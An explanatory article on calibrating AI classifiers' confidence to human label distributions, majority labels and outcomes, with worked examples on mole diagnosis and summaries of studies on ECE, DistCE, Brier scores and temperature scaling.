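# Calibrating AI confidence to human label distributions and to human decisions

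## What is a model's confidence supposed to match?

Many AI models attach a probability, called a confidence score, to each answer. An image classifier might label a photograph "malignant" with a score of 0.8, which the user will usually read as an 80% chance that the label is right. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so about eighty out of a hundred answers with a score of 0.8 should be right. Weather forecasters have long used this standard, under which rain should fall on about one in five of the days with a 20% forecast. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to classifiers and language models.

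Many AI classifications, unlike rain forecasts, can be checked only against labels that people wrote, and those people often disagreed. The model's confidence may then go to another person, who has to act on the case. A developer calibrating a model therefore has to decide what "correct" means, and different definitions lead to different confidence numbers.

Suppose ten doctors look at a photograph of a mole. Seven say it is benign and three say it is malignant. A biopsy would show which it is, and one doctor, who has an AI model to help her, must decide whether to order one. The developer could have fitted the model's confidence to any of five targets.

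| Target | Ideal number for this mole | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label: what most of the ten doctors say | 0 for "malignant" | One agreed label per mole |
| Human label distribution: the share of doctors who give each label | 0.3 for "malignant" | The separate labels of individual doctors |
| Outcome: what the biopsy finds | 0.2 for "malignant", if one in five such moles is a melanoma | Biopsy results |
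| The deciding doctor's own choice | 0.9 for "biopsy", if she orders one for nine in ten such moles | Records of her past choices |
| Her decision after seeing the AI | Whatever number leads her to decide best | Experiments in which doctors see the AI |

The 0.2 and the 0.9 are invented for the example.

### Five targets for one mole

Confidence is usually matched to the majority label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, use skin lesions as one example of how this goes wrong. Dermatologists can disagree about a lesion for good reasons, but a vote turns their disagreement into a single answer that looks certain. If a model fit the vote perfectly, our doctor could not tell from its confidence that three colleagues had said malignant. Tao and colleagues want the model to report the human label distribution instead, meaning how likely a randomly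 chosen expert is to give each label.

The resulting 0.3 describes doctors' judgements, and converting it into a risk of cancer takes more data. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) works through a hypothetical breast scan with the same 70:30 split. The model gives a 70% chance that a reference radiologist would label the scan "probably benign" and a 30% chance of "low suspicion". If 1% of "probably benign" scans and 6% of "low suspicion" scans turn out to be cancer, the patient's risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 2.5%. The two cancer rates have to come from patients with known outcomes, so collecting more radiologists' opinions would not supply them. The calculation also assumes that the scan holds no further information about cancer once the category is known, which may be false.

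Outcomes also depend on human judgement, since people have to read a biopsy result off a slide. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight expert pathologists review 792 suspicious lesions. All eight agreed on only 424 of them (53.5%), and on 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue. So "outcome" in the mole example means the best available finding about the tissue, which still includes some human judgement. It still differs from an opinion about the mole before biopsy. The panel contradicted the treating dermatologists' clinical impression in about a third of cases.

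The other problem is missing data. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a case study on recovery after cardiac arrest, notes that historical records often include an outcome only if someone made a particular decision. For example, doctors seldom biopsy a mole that everybody finds harmless, so biopsy results are scarcest for the moles that doctors were most sure were harmless.

A model of the deciding doctor's own choice forecasts her behaviour. *Jury Learning* (2022) took a step towards this with a model that predicts each annotator's label and combines the predictions for a chosen panel. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the decisions of 591 people across twelve psychological tasks. The model uses a person's choices in one task to predict their choices in another, and it did so better than an earlier behavioural model, including for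 people absent from its training data. Such a model is useful for simulation but limited as a source of advice, because a perfect forecast of the doctor's choices would reproduce her mistakes, such as overlooking a certain kind of melanoma.

A model's confidence can also be chosen solely to improve the decision a doctor makes after seeing it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, predicted how people would use AI advice and then altered the displayed confidence to improve their final answers. Their results suggest that overstating a well-calibrated model's confidence can help. With this approach, the best confidence to display for a mole may match neither the share of doctors who would call it cancerous nor the probability that it is cancerous.

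When researchers speak of calibrating a model to humans, they most often mean matching its confidence to the human label distribution. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, call this "calibration to human uncertainty", or "human calibration". But others use similar terms for different standards, and a model could do well by one and badly by another. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, want the AI's confidence to fit with the confidence the decision-maker already has, so that the chance of the outcome never falls when both rise. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), "human calibration" is people's skill at giving probabilities that match the facts. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure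 a "calibration gap", finding that a language model's own confidence tracked its accuracy much better than people's confidence in its answers did.

### Calibration and its error, in numbers

For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the model's score and let *y* be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The model is calibrated if, for every score it uses, the average of *y* among the cases with score *p* equals *p*. Under this definition, *y* can come from a biopsy result, a majority vote or the label of one doctor drawn at random.

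If a model gives a mole a 0.3 probability of being malignant, one biopsy cannot show whether that probability was right. As *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) notes, most inputs have only one observed outcome, so people usually pool cases with similar scores and compare those scores with how often the outcome occurred. When ten doctors label the same mole, their labels give a frequency for that mole without any pooling.

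The standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts *N* cases into groups by score, takes the gap between average score and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\right|$$

where *n*ₘ is the number of cases in group *m*. (With several possible labels, researchers usually track only the model's top answer and how often it is correct. In the example below that version gives the same results.)

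Imagine a hundred moles, each seen by ten doctors, and a model that always reports the exact share of doctors who say malignant.

| Score for "malignant" | Moles | Malignant on biopsy | Gap to biopsy | Majority label | Gap to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 0.00 | Benign | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 6 (20%) | 0.10 | Benign | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 (70%) | 0.10 | Malignant | 0.20 |

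Judged against the biopsies, the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.05. Judged against the majority label, it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.18. Judged against a randomly drawn doctor, it is zero, because by construction 30% of doctors say malignant whenever the model reports 0.3. The same model gets three different ECEs on the same moles, so where people disagree, reporting that a model "has an ECE of 0.05" means little without saying what it was measured against. Tao and colleagues report the random-doctor version as "true-label ECE", which is easy to mistake for the biopsy version; "random-annotator ECE" would be a clearer name. Baan and colleagues compare the model's distribution with the distribution of human labels case by case, using a distance they call DistCE.

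ECE can also jump when the scores change only slightly, as Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to every mole in a set where half are malignant. Its ECE is zero. If the score shifts to 0.501 for the malignant moles and 0.499 for the benign ones, all the moles scored 0.501 are malignant and none of those scored 0.499 are. The ECE rises to about 0.5, even though the model has, if anything, become more informative. Grouping scores into wide ranges dampens the effect, but the result then depends on where the boundaries are.

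### Why calibration is not enough

Of the hundred moles in the table, 25 are malignant. Suppose a second model ignores the photographs and reports 0.25 every time. It is perfectly calibrated against the biopsies, because exactly a quarter of the cases it scores 0.25 are malignant, and its ECE of 0 is lower than the first model's 0.05. But it is useless to our doctor, because she will order a biopsy for all hundred patients or for none, whatever risk she considers high enough. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* uses the same construction to show that calibration and informativeness are separate properties.

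The second model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to malignant moles than to benign ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant mole has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.78 for the model in the table and 0.5 for the constant model, which is no better than chance.

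Good discrimination isn't enough on its own either. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) imagine dividing by 100 all the probabilities from a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would now get a score so low that she would be advised against advanced surgery.

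### One score for both

A scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty once the answer is in. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise the expected penalty only by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, the squared difference (*p* − *y*)², has this property. If the true chance is *q* and the model reports *p*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

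which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Let *y* be the label of a randomly drawn doctor for our mole, so that *q* = 0.3. Reporting 0.3 costs 0.21 on average and reporting 0 costs 0.30.

The plain difference |*p* − *y*| behaves quite differently, though it looks just as reasonable. Under this rule, reporting 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 0 gives only 0.30, so a model scores better by reporting that nobody said malignant. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference in training language models on human choices. A reward for matching the observed answer exactly favours the most common answer, while a proper scoring rule favours the full distribution of answers. The choice of score can therefore move a model from the human label distribution to the majority label without any change in the data. But a proper rule favours the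 distribution of whatever answers it is computed on, so with biopsy results the Brier score would pull the model towards 0.2.

The Brier score also splits into parts that correspond to the two properties above:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability here means calibration error, the average squared gap between score and observed frequency, so lower is better. Resolution measures discrimination as the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every model. The split into these three terms is exact when all cases in a group share one score, as they do here. The two models have the following values when judged against the biopsies.

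| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of doctors who say malignant | 0.0050 | 0.0525 | 0.1875 | 0.1400 |
| Always 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The constant model wins on calibration and loses overall.

Real evaluations can go wrong in the same way. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a comparison in which Gupta and Ramdas had ranked, by calibration error alone, methods for recalibrating image classifiers. The top-ranked method replaced each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin, without making the results sum to one. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred classes, Resin found that this method cut the reliability term by about 90% but more than doubled the Brier score and lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%.

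### Three separate claims

Praise for a calibrated model can rest on any of three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

**A model's confidence can be calibrated to match how people label a case.** Checking this takes several people's labels for each case and a measure of the distance between the distribution of those labels and the model's confidence. In medicine, for example, the check doesn't require showing doctors the model's output or confirming diagnoses by biopsy.

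**The confidence could be used well.** This standard concerns the information in the signal and assumes an ideal user. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that if a prediction is calibrated against the outcome, someone who has only that prediction and wants the highest expected payoff can safely treat it as the true probability. The model in the table matches the ten doctors perfectly but fails this test. Suppose our doctor wants a biopsy whenever the risk reaches 25%, which means she accepts three needless biopsies for each melanoma found. If she takes the score of 0.3 at face value, she biopsies thirty patients whose actual risk is 20%. She could correct for this if she knew that 0.3 means 0.2, but no correction would help her tell patients apart with the constant model, which gives them all the same score. The theorem doesn't account for her own examination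 of the mole, and a score that works for someone with no other information may combine badly with what she already believes.

**A model's confidence can be judged by whether people make better decisions with it.** Testing this requires comparing decisions people make with and without the score, or with different versions of it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that although many calibration methods exist, little is known about how people react to a calibrated model compared with the uncalibrated original. Van Calster and colleagues warn that good calibration and discrimination do not justify claiming that a model can aid decisions about surgery.

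## How is agreement with the human label distribution measured?

Calibration studies usually compute a model's expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority label. Baan and colleagues showed why this is misleading when people disagree. Suppose doctors split 70 to 30 in favour of "benign" on each of a hundred moles, and a model reports that same split for each one. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is 0.7, so its ECE is 0.3. A model that reports 100% "benign" for every mole has an ECE of 0, even though 30% of the doctors disagree with that label.

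The problem also arises with splits other than 70:30. Ties aside, a model that reports the human label distribution exactly will always pick the majority label, so its ECE is 1 minus the average share of people who chose that label. The more people disagree, the worse calibrated the model looks. To lower its ECE, a developer would have to make its probabilities match the human label distribution less closely.

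Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of a short text and a statement. They decided whether the statement was definitely correct given the text, definitely incorrect, or neither. When the text described a woman crafting a design on a loom and the statement said she was sewing, 35 people chose "correct", 34 "incorrect" and 31 "neither". The dataset's creators picked pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so disagreement is more common here than in ordinary text.

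The table compares RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, with an "exact" model that reports the hundred votes. DistCE is the distance between the model's distribution and the human distribution on one case, and 0 is a perfect match.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
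| Mean DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The exact model has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. When Baan and colleagues tested it, it cut ECE by almost four fifths but lowered mean DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. They chose the constant on the test cases themselves, to give the method its best chance of lowering ECE. After scaling, they found fewer very large errors but also fewer cases where the model matched people almost perfectly.

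To judge how large the model's errors were, they built two stand-ins for a realistically good model by drawing 20 of the 100 votes for each pair. The two stand-ins had nearly identical spreads of error, while RoBERTa's errors were much larger with or without scaling. The comparison slightly favors the stand-ins, because the 100 votes used for scoring include the 20 they were built from.

Choosing between two trained models by ECE can also mean picking the one further from the human label distribution. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fine-tuned one model on ChaosNLI's majority labels and another on its full distributions. The majority-label model had the better ECE (0.036 against 0.098), but its average squared distance from the human distribution was larger (0.118 against 0.079).

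### Distances for a single case

Let *f* be the model's probability for a label and *h* the share of people who choose it. DistCE is half the sum of the absolute differences, which statisticians call the total variation distance:

$$\text{DistCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |f_c - h_c|$$

DistCE runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. With two labels, it is the gap between the model's probability and the human share, so a model that gives a label a probability of 0.9 when 70% of doctors chose it has a DistCE of 0.2. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports DistCE alongside accuracy against the majority label. Some papers, including *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), leave out the factor of one half and report the "Manhattan distance", which doubles the value for the same error.

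Baan and colleagues proposed two other measures. The entropy error is the entropy of the model's distribution minus the entropy of the human distribution. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when all the probability is on one label and 1 bit when the probability is split evenly between two. A negative error means the model's distribution is less spread out than the human one. The ranking score is the share of cases in which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as people do.

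Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is also common. It averages the logarithm of *h*/*f*, weighting each label by the share of people who chose it:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{c} h_c \log \frac{h_c}{f_c}$$

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of expected calibration error (ECE), on the grounds that ECE takes only the most likely label into account. KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that anyone chose. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes it as more stable than KL. Papers abbreviate both the divergence and the distance as "JSD", so a JSD of 0.04 in one paper can be the same result as 0.20 in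 another.

These measures can rank different models first. Suppose doctors may also answer "unclear", and for one mole 60% say benign, 30% unclear and 10% malignant. Three models give the following results, with logarithms in base 2.

| Model: benign / unclear / malignant | DistCE | Entropy error | Same order as doctors? | KL | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.60 / 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | No | 0.32 | 0.27 |
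| B: 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.41 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| C: 0.60 / 0.40 / 0 | 0.10 | −0.32 | Yes | Infinite | 0.23 |

Model C has the lowest DistCE even though it gives zero probability to "malignant", which one doctor in ten chose. DistCE treats a drop from 10% to 0% the same as a drop from 60% to 50%. KL is infinite for this case, which reveals the omission but also makes the average over a whole test set infinite, however good the model is on other cases. Model A has zero entropy error because its distribution has the same entropy as the doctors', even though it favors the wrong labels. Model B has a perfect ranking score and would keep it if it raised "benign" to 0.98, as long as "unclear" stayed ahead of "malignant".

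None of the measures in the table accounts for how far apart two labels are. A model that reports 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 puts 0.2 less probability on "benign" and 0.2 more on "malignant" than the human labels do. Its DistCE is 0.20, the same as for model A, which moved 0.2 from "unclear" to "malignant". The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability moves, and gives 0.4 for the first model and 0.2 for model A. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) adopted it for rating scales in a competition on predicting annotators' disagreement.

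On ChaosNLI, the extra measures help explain what temperature scaling did. The ranking score stayed at 0.62 because dividing all the scores by one constant cannot change their order. The average size of the entropy error fell from 0.30 to 0.21, but the model's predictions went from being more concentrated than the human votes to being less concentrated. The ranking score is less reliable when the votes are close. For the woman at the loom, they were 35, 34 and 31, so another hundred annotators could easily have produced a different order.

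The distance between a model's predictions and the human label distribution can also shrink without the model learning anything about which cases people dispute. Kohli trained models on majority labels blended with a uniform distribution, which makes every prediction less confident. At one setting, KL divergence fell from 0.226 to 0.175, but the correlation between the model's entropy and people's entropy stayed at about 0.48, compared with 0.64 for the model trained on real label distributions. That correlation is more useful than the drop in KL to a developer who wants to know which moles deserve a second opinion.

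### Scoring against a random annotator

Tao and colleagues accept the case against majority labels but keep ECE. For their version, random-annotator ECE, they draw one label for each case from its human label distribution and compute ordinary ECE against the drawn labels, using 15 confidence groups. They repeat this 100 times and average the results. They reason that a user typically meets one person's judgement at a time, so confidence of 0.7 should mean that a random annotator agrees 70% of the time.

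Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give a more general argument for scoring against individuals. Suppose 60% of people find each comment in a set offensive, and a classifier flags all of them. A random person agrees with the classifier 60% of the time. Scoring against the majority vote of three people raises measured agreement to about 65%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. Resnick and colleagues prove that scoring against one random rater gives an unbiased estimate of average agreement. When there are more raters, they recommend scoring against each one separately and averaging the results. This applies where the judgements themselves matter. Where there is an objective answer, such as a biopsy result, and a mistake does equal harm on easy and hard cases, they recommend scoring against that answer.

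Random-annotator ECE resolves the original complaint, since a model that reports the human distribution exactly is calibrated by this standard. But it still pools cases, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose 95% of doctors say benign for half the moles and 55% do for the other half. If a model says benign with confidence 0.75 for every mole, its answer will match a random doctor's 75% of the time, so its random-annotator ECE is 0. But its confidence is off by 0.20 on every mole, so its mean DistCE is 0.20.

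(In a finite test set the ECE would come out slightly above 0, at about 0.01 for a thousand moles. The drawn labels rarely average exactly 75%, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as error. Averaging over 100 rounds steadies this figure without removing it.)

Real models can also score better on random-annotator ECE and worse on Brier score. On ChaosNLI, Tao and colleagues compared temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels, with a method that maps the model's top confidence to the share of annotators who agree. The second method cut random-annotator ECE from 0.106 to 0.027 but had a worse Brier score, 0.549 against 0.537. Random-annotator ECE uses only the top label's probability, so it does not measure damage to the rest of the distribution or a loss of detail between cases. Tao and colleagues report Brier scores alongside it for reasons like this.

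### Does DistCE favour honest reporting?

DistCE is not a proper scoring rule when the test set contains only one doctor's label for each mole, although Baan and colleagues list being proper among its advantages over ECE. With one label, DistCE is the absolute difference |*p* − *y*|, which *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes is not proper. If 70% of all doctors would call a mole benign, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30.

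The claim holds if the test set contains the exact human distribution, because only a perfect match then gives a DistCE of 0. Real test sets contain only a sample of labels, so the sample size matters. In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) worked out the theory for a different problem, comparing simulated temperatures with a limited number of observed ones. They call a distance "*k*-proper" if honest reporting has the lowest expected error when there are *k* observations. The Wasserstein distance is generally not *k*-proper for finite *k* and becomes proper only in the limit of infinitely many observations. For two labels coded 0 and 1, the usual Wasserstein distance equals DistCE.

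The next table shows this for the mole with a true split of 70 to 30. Each error is the expected DistCE against the observed share.

| Annotators | Error of honest report (0.70) | Error of reporting 1.00 | Best report | Error of best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.300 | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.300 | 0.67 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.173 | 0.300 | 0.80 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.112 | 0.300 | 0.70 | 0.112 |
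| 100 | 0.036 | 0.300 | 0.70 | 0.036 |

With as few as three annotators, reporting the true share gives a lower expected absolute error than claiming certainty, and with ten it is the best possible report. The best report can differ from the true share because expected absolute error is lowest at the median of the shares the annotators could produce. With five annotators, for example, those shares are multiples of 0.2, and the median is 0.8.

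More lopsided cases need more annotators. If 95% of doctors would say benign, reporting 100% has a lower expected DistCE than reporting the true 95% when there are fewer than 14 annotators, because the most likely result is that nobody in the sample dissents. A model can therefore score better by leaving out rare opinions, which in medicine may be the ones worth knowing about. Adding more moles to the test set doesn't help, because the same bias affects each one.

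The competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe used cross-entropy, a proper score, in earlier editions, but the organisers switched to Manhattan and Wasserstein distances for 2025, citing research that found cross-entropy counterintuitive. Their irony dataset has about five annotators per item, and their sarcasm dataset has four to six. With five annotators and a true split of 90 to 10, predicting the true split gives an expected DistCE of 0.118, while predicting unanimity gives a lower (better) value of 0.100. A team could therefore have improved its score on such items by predicting more agreement than it believed there was.

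The Brier score avoids the problem however many annotators there are. With *k* of them, a true share *q* and a report *p*, the expected squared distance from the observed share is

$$(p-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{k}$$

The second term is sampling noise, which adds the same amount to every model's score and shrinks as annotators are added. With at least two labels per case, an evaluator can also estimate the noise as *s*(1 − *s*)/(*k* − 1), where *s* is the observed share, and subtract it. Noise also adds the same expected amount to every model's KL divergence when the weights come from people's labels, as in the formula above. This isn't true of the Jensen–Shannon distance, so noise can favor an overconfident report. With one annotator and a 70:30 split, a report of 70% has an expected distance of 0.50, while a report of 100% has 0.30.

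Combining DistCE with Resnick and colleagues' advice can favor false certainty. Suppose annotators split 70/30 between two labels, and an evaluator computes DistCE against each annotator separately and averages the results. A model that reports the 70/30 split then gets an error of 0.42, while one that is certain of the majority label gets 0.30, however many annotators there are. To avoid this, the evaluator has to combine the labels into one distribution before computing DistCE. With the Brier score, the order doesn't affect which model scores better.

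### How many annotators are enough?

Even when reporting the true distribution gives the lowest expected DistCE, a perfect model will not score 0. Sampling alone leaves an error of 0.11 with ten annotators and about 0.04 with a hundred, as the honest column in the table shows. The exact model in the ChaosNLI study scored 0 only because it reported the same hundred votes that served as the reference. RoBERTa's 0.22 in that study is far more than sampling could explain with a hundred annotators, but a perfect model could score 0.22 with three.

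One way to judge a model's distance from human labels is therefore to compare it with the distance between two sets of human labels. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found a total variation distance of 0.49 between a group of language models and human annotators on its most detailed set of labels. The distance between one set of human labels and another, averaged over ten splits, was 0.45, and a randomised baseline scored 0.75. A model could score below 0.45, because comparing two small groups of people adds sampling noise from both, but the result suggests that little of the 0.49 was due to the models.

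Recent guidance on how many annotators to use depends on the purpose. Kohli trained models on labels from between 3 and 100 annotators per case and measured how much of the benefit of using all 100 remained with fewer.

| Annotators per training case | Share of improvement in KL | Share of improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

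Ten annotators were nearly enough to get a model's distributions close to people's, but learning which cases people dispute took 20 to 50. Kohli explains that KL depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which a few annotators can estimate, whereas entropy also depends on the smaller shares. An exploratory test on conversation safety ratings showed a similar pattern.

These figures are about training data and do not show that ten annotators suffice for a test set, because Kohli evaluated every model in the table against all 100. Two other results are more relevant to evaluation. The entropy of 3 annotators' labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for 10 annotators and 0.85 for 20. And when Kohli trained a model on 80 annotators and scored it against the other 20, its KL was 0.171, compared with 0.136 for the model trained and scored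 on all 100. Sampling noise probably explains most of that difference, since training on 80 annotators instead of 100 should barely change the KL.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reaches a similar number by a different approach. It estimates how polarised annotators are about each item, and finds that the estimates improve only marginally beyond 20 annotators. Twenty is therefore a reasonable target for measuring disagreement on individual cases, although neither study tested medical images. A label that one doctor in twenty would choose will still be missing from more than a third of samples of 20 doctors.

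Few datasets have that many labels per case. With only a handful, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues' advice applies, which is to rank models with a distance that is proper at any sample size, because it is hard to tell when a sample is large enough for other distances. A developer who can afford 10,000 labels could collect 20 for each of 500 moles, which would show how far the model's predictions are from the doctors' labels on particular moles and which moles the doctors disagree about. Two labels for each of 5,000 moles would be too few to show either, but would usually give a less variable estimate of the average Brier score. Random-annotator ECE needs only one label per mole.

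## How are models fitted to the human label distribution, and how close do they come?

The simplest way to bring a model's confidence closer to people's labels is to adjust its output without changing the model itself. Temperature scaling does this with a single number.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each label. It then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides every logit *z* by a constant *T* before that step:

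$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives our mole a logit of 3 for "benign" and 0 for "malignant". Without scaling (*T* = 1), its confidence in "benign" is 95%. A temperature of 2 lowers that to 82%, and 3.5 lowers it to 70%. Temperatures below 1 raise it above 95%. To choose *T*, a developer takes labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on and finds the temperature that gives the lowest average −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to a case's label.

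### Why majority labels leave too much confidence

That last step usually uses majority labels. If doctors split 70:30 in favour of "benign" on every mole in the set, and the model gives each mole the logits above, the majority label is always "benign", so the average keeps falling as *T* approaches 0 and the model's confidence approaches 100%. If the developer uses individual doctors' labels instead, three in ten are "malignant", and the best temperature is about 3.5, which gives the correct confidence of 70%.

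On real data, the model's mistakes keep *T* from falling toward zero, because a low temperature raises the loss whenever the model's top answer differs from the majority label. A temperature fitted to majority labels therefore depends on how often the model disagrees with the majority, not on how often people disagree with each other. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority labels lead to a lower temperature than the full human label distribution does. Their proof applies to disputed cases where the model picks the majority label and its confidence is higher than the share of people who chose that label.

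They demonstrated the problem with three clusters of artificial data points. Annotators all agree on the labels in the outer two clusters and split 70:30 on the middle one. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling then cut its ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised its random-annotator ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard methods gave a random-annotator ECE within 0.1 percentage points of 9.64%. For all three methods, the remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster.

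This example is harsher than most real cases. The small network started out underconfident by the majority-label standard, so the fitted temperature of 0.62 made it more confident. Real classifiers usually start out overconfident, and temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowers their confidence, but not enough. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 51 people for each of 10,000 small photographs. For one image classifier on this dataset, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distributions. If there were only two possible labels, an answer with a raw confidence of 99.8% would drop to 95% at the first temperature and 87% at the second. The classifier's random-annotator ECE was 4.97% before scaling, 4.29% with the first temperature and 1.51% with the second.

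More flexible methods don't help if they are also fitted to majority labels. Dirichlet calibration replaces temperature scaling's single constant with a matrix of weights, so it can also move probability from one label to another. When fitted to majority labels, it did worse than temperature scaling in seven of Tao and colleagues' eight combinations of model and dataset, but it did far better in all eight when fitted to the full distributions.

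### What the remedies need

Tao and colleagues' remedies differ mainly in the labels they require. The table gives random-annotator ECE for one model on each of three datasets.

| Labels available | Method | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI | Skin lesions (simulated annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Ordinary temperature scaling | 4.29% | 10.55% | 18.72% |
| Majority labels | Temperature scaling with softened labels | 1.57% | 4.16% | 9.34% |
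| One person's label per case | Temperature scaling on those labels | 1.45% | 2.82% | 10.09% |
| Full distribution | Dirichlet calibration | 1.25% | 2.57% | 8.35% |

One label per case works almost as well as the full distribution for choosing a temperature, because the developer is estimating only one number from thousands of cases. If 30% of doctors would call a kind of mole malignant, about 30% of the labels for such moles will be "malignant", even when each mole has only one label. But the annotators have to be assigned at random, because if one doctor labelled everything, the model's confidence would be calibrated to that doctor. The developer also can't use this method to identify which moles doctors dispute. Kohli found that 20 to 50 labels per training case were useful for that.

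The softened-label method uses the model's own uncertainty in place of missing data on annotator disagreement. If the model gives the majority label 80% on average, the method spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all the labels and fits the temperature to these targets. This works if the model's average uncertainty happens to be close to the annotators' disagreement. It nearly failed for one skin-lesion classifier, where it chose a temperature of 3.98, while fitting to the full distributions gave 2.68. Replacing the model's average uncertainty with a fixed 10% left the CIFAR-10H classifier worse calibrated than ordinary temperature scaling did.

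With real annotators, Dirichlet calibration on the full distribution lowered random-annotator ECE by 71–84% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, and the softened labels lowered it by 47–77%. On two skin-lesion datasets for which Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators, Dirichlet calibration lowered it by 55–87%, and the softened labels by as little as 9%.

The simulation drew each label from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. For example, every melanoma, whether obvious or borderline, had a 73% chance of being labeled "melanoma". These two datasets therefore can't show whether a model's confidence would be lower on the melanomas that doctors dispute.

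The gains are also smaller when measured case by case. On ChaosNLI, the full-distribution method lowered random-annotator ECE by 76%, but log loss fell only from 0.886 to 0.839. Annotators' disagreement adds the same amount to both log losses, so the average KL divergence from the human distribution also fell by 0.047. The method uses only the model's logits. If the model gives the same logits to a mole that everyone finds harmless and to one that doctors disagree about, no adjustment of its output can separate them.

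### Training on people's disagreement

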